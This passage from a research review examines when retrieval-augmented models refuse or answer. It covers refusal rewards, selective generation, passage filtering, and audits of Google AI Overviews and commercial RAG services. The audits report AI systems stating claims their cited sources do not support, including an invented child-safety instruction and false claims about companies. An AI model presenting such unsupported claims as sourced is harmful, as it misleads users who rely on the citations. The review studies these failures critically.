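Changing the score for a refusal raised the refusal rate from almost zero to more than a third, which is strong evidence that the reward contributes to guessing. Correct answers fell by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9 points, so the change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good (7.8/28.9).

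Before training, the model refused more often and made fewer errors when Wei and colleagues sampled more replies to each CRAG question and took the most common one. Both supervised training on answers and training with the first reward suppressed this useful tendency, and the model then almost never refused, however many replies they sampled.

The new reward did not produce the indiscriminate refusals seen with R-Tuning. On GSM8K, the model declined to answer 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined to answer 84.5%.

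Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for refusing. The thresholds below come from the earlier formula, (k + a)/(k + 1), where k = 1 and a is the refusal reward.

| Reward for a refusal | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for refusals is best and that a positive reward causes too many. That conclusion depends on their score, which subtracts one point for each wrong answer and so matches the reward they prefer. Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by 3.6 points. The higher reward would be better wherever the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.7 (6.1/3.6). Do Rosario and colleagues, for example, use a penalty of 4.

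These trials don't show whether the models refused the questions their documents couldn't answer and answered the rest. The reward compares each answer with a key, so a correct answer from memory earns a full point even if no document supports it. The results also combine questions with sufficient and insufficient context, so they give neither a missed-refusal rate nor a false-refusal rate. The models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

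According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), developers train most leading search agents with a reward of 1 for a final answer that matches the key and 0 for anything else, including a refusal. The paper proposes training in which a refusal is a permitted final output. This might help agents that find a defect in a question and answer anyway, but it would not help agents that never find one.

### Selective generation

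Retraining can change a model's behaviour in unintended ways, as R-Tuning did in mathematics. Selective generation leaves the model alone and uses a separate program to decide which of its answers to show. Joren and colleagues combined the model's confidence with a label for whether the context was sufficient:

1. The generator produces an answer and a confidence score c between 0 and 1.
2. A second, smaller model reads the question and documents and gives a label s, which is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient.
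3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past examples, turns c and s into a probability.
4. The system shows the answer if that probability reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise refuses.

The researchers fitted the regression to predict wrong answers. The equivalent formula for right ones is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁ · c + w₂ · s)))

where b, w₁ and w₂ are numbers learned from the examples. With invented values of b = −2, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, an answer with a confidence of 0.8 gets a probability of 0.80 if the context is sufficient and 0.60 if it isn't. A threshold of 0.7 would show the first and suppress the second. An answer with a confidence of 1 would pass even with insufficient context, at 0.73. The method therefore allows some correct answers from memory, which a rule of always refusing on insufficient context would lose.

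Adding the sufficiency label to the model's confidence helped in most of the tests, which suggests that confidence alone does not fully account for missing evidence. At the same coverage (the share of questions answered), the combined method raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. On HotpotQA, Gemma 27B gained over 10% when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gained over 5% when it answered about 70% of the questions.

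On MuSiQue, the regression gave Gemma's sufficiency label a weight of zero, so there was no gain. Joren and colleagues attribute this to the model's low accuracy there, 18.4% overall, which let confidence alone predict most errors. The labeling method may also have contributed. The second model could process only a limited amount of text, so they split the documents into 1,600-token chunks and called the context sufficient if any single chunk was. If the two passages about Harriet Boyle fell into different chunks, neither chunk would be sufficient, and the label would be wrong.

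The study reports accuracy at each level of coverage, so it doesn't show how many of the refusals were needless.

### Filtering one passage at a time

Many systems try to remove distractors before generation by checking each passage separately and dropping those that fail. On multi-hop questions, this can delete the evidence. For the Norwick question, an entailment model might test whether each passage supports the claim "The architect of the Norwick Library was born in Dunmere." The first gold passage names Boyle as the architect but gives no birthplace, and the second gives Boyle's birthplace but doesn't mention the library. Neither supports the claim alone, so a strict filter rejects both, although together they prove it.

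In *Verification Without Sufficiency*, Kumar (2026) measured how well an entailment model separates gold passages from distractors. The claims given to the model left the answer open, as in "was born in a place", because a real system wouldn't know the answer. The AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.927 on single-hop questions from SQuAD, but only 0.643 on HotpotQA, 0.560 on MuSiQue and 0.523 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

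Several checks support the explanation that single passages are insufficient. With the correct answer written into the claim, the AUC for single HotpotQA passages was 0.664. When Kumar checked passages in pairs, the AUC for identifying the complete gold pair was 0.881. The extra text in a pair does not explain this higher AUC, because a gold passage paired with a distractor was longer on average than a gold pair but had a much lower entailment score (0.127 versus 0.540).

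Similarity search has a related weakness. On 2WikiMultiHopQA questions built like the Norwick one, it separated gold passages that lacked the answer from distractors with an AUC of 0.979, but the AUC was only 0.708 for gold passages that contained the answer. The difference disappeared when the question named the subjects of both gold passages, as comparison questions do.

Kumar then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the top five retrieved passages, with and without filtering. The table shows exact-match scores, and those for MuSiQue cover only two-hop questions.

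| Passages in the prompt | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 55.0% | 42.2% | 40.9% |
| All five retrieved | 47.0% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Top two after reranking | 47.8% | 34.2% | 17.8% |
| Those the filter kept | 33.6% | 27.8% | 9.7% |

Filtering lowered accuracy by 6.2 to 13.4 points. The share of gold passages that reached the generator fell from 74–92% to 35–46%. A looser cut-off would not have solved the problem, because the loosest one tested still rejected about 84% of the HotpotQA gold passages that contained the answer.

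None of the practical selection methods was significantly better than passing on all five passages. The gold-only row shows that better selection could still help considerably, although some of its advantage comes from including evidence that retrieval had missed.

Kumar concludes that filtering does more harm to more capable generators. On HotpotQA, the gap between the filter and the best practical method grew from 4.6 points for a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 19.4 for a 3-billion-parameter one. On MuSiQue, however, the gap was 1.9 points for the smallest model, 11.2 for the middle one and 8.1 for the largest. The smallest model could barely use the evidence, so filtering could do little harm. Much larger models might behave differently.

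### Splitting the question

The proposed fix is to check each passage against one step of the question. For the Norwick question, the first step is "Who designed the Norwick Library?", which the first gold passage alone can answer. The second step then becomes "Where was Harriet Boyle born?", which the second gold passage alone can answer.

MuSiQue includes the sub-questions behind each question, so Kumar could test this with the same entailment model and passages. Using the original question to find the passage needed at a later step gave an AUC of 0.546. Using the correct sub-question, with earlier answers filled in, raised the AUC to 0.840, and it stayed above 0.8 for questions with two, three and four links.

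A working system has to write its own sub-questions. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote them from the question alone, the AUC was 0.533, slightly worse than without splitting. When it could also read the top retrieved passage, the AUC was 0.637, which achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Nearly all of that gain came from two-link questions, and there was no gain when the top passage was not gold.

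The filter can still fail if the first step wrongly names Peter Lund. The second sub-question then becomes "Where was Peter Lund born?", which the distractor fully answers, so the filter would approve "Aldby". Splitting the question helps only if something also catches errors in the first step. The register of sub-questions tried with search agents had a similar limit, because the same model decided when each entry was resolved.

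Kumar did not test whether the repair leads to better answers, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee that it will. When Kumar tried selecting passages in pairs, the AUC was 0.811, but the top-ranked pair was the right one only 44.4% of the time, and the generator did no better than with all five passages.

Yoran and colleagues used sub-questions for verification in 2023, although Kumar writes that nobody appears to do this. Their system answered each question twice, with and without retrieval. An entailment model then checked the final answer and every intermediate answer against all the retrieved text together. If any check failed, the system gave the answer it had produced without retrieval. This filter kept retrieval from lowering accuracy on any of five benchmarks, whereas unfiltered search results had lowered it on two. But it also discarded useful evidence and reduced the gains on explicit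 multi-hop questions. The researchers examined cases where the filter had rejected helpful text and found that the entailment model was wrong in about half of them.

Falling back on memory also produces ungrounded answers. A system restricted to its documents could use the same check to trigger a refusal, but the filter's strictness would then make it refuse some questions its documents could answer.

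### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before answering might help a model reject distractors more than it helps it notice missing evidence. A model that rereads the prompt can find the gold passages if they are there, but if they are missing, nothing in the text shows that they are missing, and longer reasoning may instead lead the model to construct a plausible link between the question and the retrieved text.

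Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on distraction from multi-hop tests in which they gave models hints naming the gold passages. The hints should help a model less if it has already found those passages. The table shows Qwen3-8B's gains on MuSiQue in percentage points.

| Position of both gold passages | Gain from hint, no reasoning | Gain from hint, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 3.0 | 2.6 |
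| Middle | 8.6 | 5.3 |
| End | 8.3 | 4.8 |

Reasoning reduced the gain by more than 3 points where evidence was hardest to notice, which suggests the model overlooked less of it. It also kept the model's accuracy steady when the hint named the wrong passages. Some of the benefit is unrelated to distractors, because reasoning raised accuracy from 42.5% to 44.7% even when the prompt contained only the gold passages. Reasoning also raised Qwen3-235B-A22B's score by 6.6 points in the noise experiments by Tan and colleagues.

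The earlier results on refusal are less consistent. Reasoning made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4 on RefusalBench, and with reasoning, most models in the *Minecraft* test correctly refused less often when they had no documents. But on the company data, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B correctly refused 18.1 points more often than the standard version. Tan and colleagues measured a smaller gain on distraction with a Qwen3 model of the same size.

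The evidence therefore suggests, but does not establish, that reasoning helps more reliably with distractors than with missing evidence. The studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, and those on distraction tested only a few models. A direct comparison would test one model with and without reasoning on the same questions, first with distractors added to the gold passages and then with one gold passage removed.

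## Audits of deployed products

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually knew which documents the model had received. An auditor of a commercial product often sees only the question, the answer and its links. The auditor can check the answer against the linked pages, but can't be sure that those pages, or the relevant parts of them, were in the model's prompt.

### Early tests

In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers, choosing only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results. They gave each excerpt to each tool and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address,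 for a total of 1,600 queries.

The tools were generally bad at declining to answer and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. Paid chatbots gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones. Some tools invented links or cited copies of an article instead of the original. Some of the publishers blocked the tools' crawlers, so a few of these failures may have started with the search. A tool that couldn't reach an article should have said so, but the replies alone don't show what each tool had found.

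The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) examined leading AI tools for legal research. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) cite it as evidence that giving a model source documents does not eliminate hallucinations or citation errors. Their own study, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, covers a product that far more people use.

### A measurement of Google AI Overviews

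AI Overviews are summaries that appear above Google's search results. A Gemini model writes them from web pages and links to its sources. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected trending US searches every day and entered them into Google using a browser with no search history. Overviews appeared for 7,583 of their 55,393 queries (13.7%). The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for other queries.

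Withholding an overview may sometimes be a kind of refusal. Google says it shows overviews when it has high confidence in their quality and withholds them on some sensitive or fast-changing topics. It doesn't publish the criteria, so outsiders can't tell how often an overview is missing because the evidence was too weak. The study therefore can't measure a missed-refusal or false-refusal rate.

To measure support, the researchers used the model Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into single claims and compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. They obtained verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

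| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 6,840 | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | 1,367 | 1.4% |

The last three groups make up the 11.0% that the researchers count as unsupported. Omission was the most common failure. One overview said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a ticketing site that none of its cited pages mentioned. Contradictions were rarer. One overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a cited page said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

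Whether a claim was supported depended little on how credible the cited site was. Citing more credible sites would therefore probably not solve the problem, since a model can still add details that the source doesn't contain.

### How exact the 11% is

Some of the claims in the 11% may have had support that the researchers missed, because they didn't collect text from social and video platforms such as Reddit and YouTube, which overviews often cite. About 60% of the omitted and incorrect claims came from overviews with at least one such link. If the missing pages supported all those claims, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%.

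Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, matched their sources. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their method, not to bad overviews. For weather searches, Google can take temperatures and forecasts from a data feed, and the cited weather page may change before a researcher saves it.

Grok may also have labelled some unsupported claims "clear". Two people checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. They found no supported claim that Grok had marked as omitted or incorrect. But 20 "clear" verdicts are too few to rule out a small error rate among the 82,933 claims with that label. If 5% of those claims were unsupported, the overall unsupported rate would rise from 11% to about 15%. In a separate check of 100 overviews, the claim-extraction step had missed about 17% of the facts, and the study did not measure how many of those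 were supported.

### An analysis for *The New York Times*

At a newspaper's request, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. It ran the searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint in Malaysia's The Star of the newspaper's April 2026 article, reports that accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning the linked sites did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56%.

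Multiplying these figures gives the share of all overviews in each group.

| Overview | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

(Oumi's own account gives 39% for correct and fully supported overviews in February.)

Users got more right answers after the change, but fewer that they could fully verify from the links. In some of the 56% of correct cases counted as ungrounded, the links may still have supported the answer itself, because Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked but required support for every claim in the overview. For example, an overview could give the right year and link to a page that confirmed it, but still count as ungrounded because the links didn't support an extra detail.

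One incorrect overview gave 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, although it opened in May 1986. The overview linked to a Facebook post that gave no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. These three sources did not meet the definition of sufficient context, and the overview should have reported the conflict instead of choosing a year.

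#### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. A spokesperson also criticised the use of one AI system to grade another, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026).

Mistakes in the answer key mainly affect the accuracy figures, because the check for support compares an overview with its sources, not the key. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's corrected version are within about 3% of each other.

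The objection about the questions is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed, and that OpenAI designed it for models without internet access. The 9% error rate may therefore not apply to everyday searches. The newspaper nevertheless combined that rate with Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The calculation also seems to assume that nearly every search produces an overview, but only 13.7% of the trending searches did.

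Oumi had people check the AI grading by its support detector, HallOumi++, on 25 accurate overviews. They found no false positives and about 3% false negatives, but the sample was small.

These objections apply less to the increase from 37% to 56% than to either figure alone, because both rounds used the same questions and method. The comparison doesn't show why support got worse. Gemini 3 may have drawn more on its memory or added more detail to its answers, or Google may have changed how it selects links. Google can also return different overviews for the same search seconds apart, which adds some noise.

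### Why 11% and 56% can both be right

The 11% is a share of single claims, and the 56% is a share of whole answers. An answer with many claims has many chances to include an unsupported one. If each of n claims is unsupported with probability u, independently of the others, then

P(at least one unsupported claim) = 1 − (1 − u)ⁿ

The overviews of trending searches had a median of 12 claims. With u = 0.11 and n = 12, the formula predicts that 75% of overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The actual share was lower, at 58.1%, because unsupported claims tended to cluster in the same overviews. Of the 7,491 overviews, 3,141 had no unsupported claims, and 205 had support for fewer than half their claims.

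The two studies got similar results for whole answers, 58% and 56%. The match is partly a coincidence, because the first figure covers all overviews and the second only correct ones. The results were further apart for single claims, of which Oumi found 33% unsupported, three times the rate for trending searches.

Some of this gap comes from the questions, since more pages cover a popular news story than an obscure SimpleQA fact. The audits also differed in what they counted as support. Many links in AI Overviews point to a particular fragment of a page, and Oumi accepted support only from those fragments, while Xu and colleagues accepted it from anywhere on any cited page. If an overview linked to the sentence about Harriet Boyle designing the library, and her birthplace appeared two paragraphs further down, Xu and colleagues would count "Dunmere" as supported, but Oumi would not.

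Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found even less support in answers to health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, they submitted more than 3,600 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, to Google in September 2026. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. The researchers estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One question came from a parent asking whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

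| | Trending searches | SimpleQA questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When tested | March–April 2026 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Text that could support a claim | Full text of every page the overview cited | The cited fragments | Pages cited for that statement |
| Unsupported | 11.0% of claims | 33% of claims | 43.3% of cited statements |

Health had been the best-supported category among the trending searches, with 94.8% of claims supported, though it included only 74 overviews. The HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and often described a personal situation that a single web page is unlikely to cover. Longer questions and those the researchers classed as high-risk were also more likely to get an overview with no links. Overviews without links made up 17.6% of the high-risk group and 6.4% of the low-risk group.

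The results also depend on the checker. Agnoli and colleagues used the public version of HallOumi. Human coders disagreed with it on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those cases they found support that the program had missed. The 56.7% figure is corrected for this, but the correction is based on those 100 statements. The newer version used for the newspaper may be more accurate. If it misses support at a similar rate, the 33% and 56% figures are too high.

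In the health study, a judge model graded the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more likely to be medically accurate than others. Checking the links is therefore a poor way to judge whether the advice is correct, although it does show whether a source for the advice exists.

### What outsiders can't learn

An auditor who finds an unsupported claim usually can't tell what caused it. Suppose an overview gives Dunmere as Harriet Boyle's birthplace and links only to a page about a library. The town may have come from the model's training data, in which case a developer would have to stop the model from answering from memory. It may instead have come from a retrieved page about Boyle that the overview didn't cite, in which case only the citation would need fixing.

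Oumi acknowledges that it assumed Gemini received the cited fragments, page titles and addresses, and that the model may also have received other parts of those pages or other pages entirely. Ordinary search results cannot substitute for a record of the prompt, because 29.8% of the sites cited in overviews of trending searches did not appear on the first page of results.

Even an obvious mistake can have two explanations. When asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an overview replied that there was no record of this. It linked to the organisation's page, which lists Ma among 165 members. If the prompt contained the whole list, the generator missed his name. If it contained only a section without his name, the error came from splitting or ranking the document. In that case, the model was right to report that it had found no evidence, but wrong to imply that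 no record existed.

For the same reason, audits like these can't measure refusal properly, because only Google can see whether the model's context was sufficient.

### Questions missing from a known collection

Some business products let customers upload their own documents, so an auditor can at least know what the collection contains. In their August 2026 test of three commercial RAG services, Do Rosario and colleagues gathered one web page for each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and uploaded the same 1,000 pages to every service. When they checked the pages, 18 didn't contain the expected answer. They used those 18 questions to test refusal, asking each one three times, for 54 trials per service.

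| Service and model | Answered despite missing evidence | Of those answers, correct | Refused, all questions | Accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 | 11.1% | 86.6% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 | 0.2% | 96.8% |

Over the full set of questions, the services were about equally accurate when they answered, at 97.0% to 98.0%. They differed far more in when they refused. Google's service almost never refused, and it gave 53 answers without evidence, of which 33 were right and 20 were wrong. The 33 right answers helped give it the highest overall accuracy. OpenAI's service came first when each wrong or ungrounded answer carried a four-point penalty.

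The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose service had the lowest rate of answers without evidence. However, they published their logs and code, and their product came last of the three on their main penalised score. They gave the OpenAI and Google services a prompt with instructions to rely on the documents and on how to decline. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept such a prompt with each request, so its service never received the instruction to decline. This makes its low rate more impressive, unless the product has built-in instructions that serve the same purpose.

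The sample is small, and asking each question three times adds little because the services mostly behaved the same way each time. Counting each question once, CustomGPT.ai answered about 3 of the 18 and OpenAI about 4, a difference that is not statistically significant. Google's service answered all 18 at least two of the three times. A result of 3 in 18 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 39%, and a result of 18 in 18 is compatible with a true rate above about 82%, so the gap between Google's service and the other two is too large to attribute to chance. This gap applies to the Google configuration tested, a Flash model with its reasoning set to the minimum. The researchers could not use Google's larger Pro model because of a daily limit on requests.

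CustomGPT.ai also declined 289 times, or in about 10% of trials, when the collection did contain the answer. In 258 of these cases, its search had returned no citations. All 289 would look like false refusals to a buyer, but in most of them the retriever was probably at fault because it had given the generator nothing to answer from. Google's service, by contrast, reported retrieved text for practically every question and answered almost regardless of what the text contained.

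Even with this design, the researchers could not see the whole process. OpenAI's service returned no comparable record of what it had retrieved. A citation from either of the other two services shows that the search found something, but the passage may not contain the answer. Models may also remember the answers, because the questions are about public facts. The researchers expect that a service that never declines to answer would invent more answers about private files, but they did not test this.

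### A German ruling on false overviews

In 2026, a German court had to decide who is responsible when an AI-generated overview makes a claim that no source supports. Two related publishing companies had sued Google over overviews that appeared when someone searched for a company's name with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overviews began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. The publishers said the model had mixed in information about unrelated companies. This resembles the error of giving Boyle Peter Lund's birthplace, but it could also damage a company's reputation.

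On 28 May, a regional court in Munich granted most of the interim injunction that the publishers had requested (LG München I, 2026). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction. German law normally holds search engines responsible for other people's pages only after someone has alerted them to an obvious violation. The court decided that this protection does not cover AI Overviews, because they are Google's own statements.

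The lack of support in the sources was central to the court's reasoning. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other company or said that they often changed names. The first source listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers. Google argued that users could see from the links that the content came from third parties, and could check it there. The court replied that liability for a statement remains even if further research could disprove it. It added that overviews would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

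The judges also noted that Google could check an overview against its source pages but had not done so, even after the publishers complained. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Reuters reported on 12 June that Google planned to appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). The company said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that the overwhelming majority of AI Overviews were accurate.
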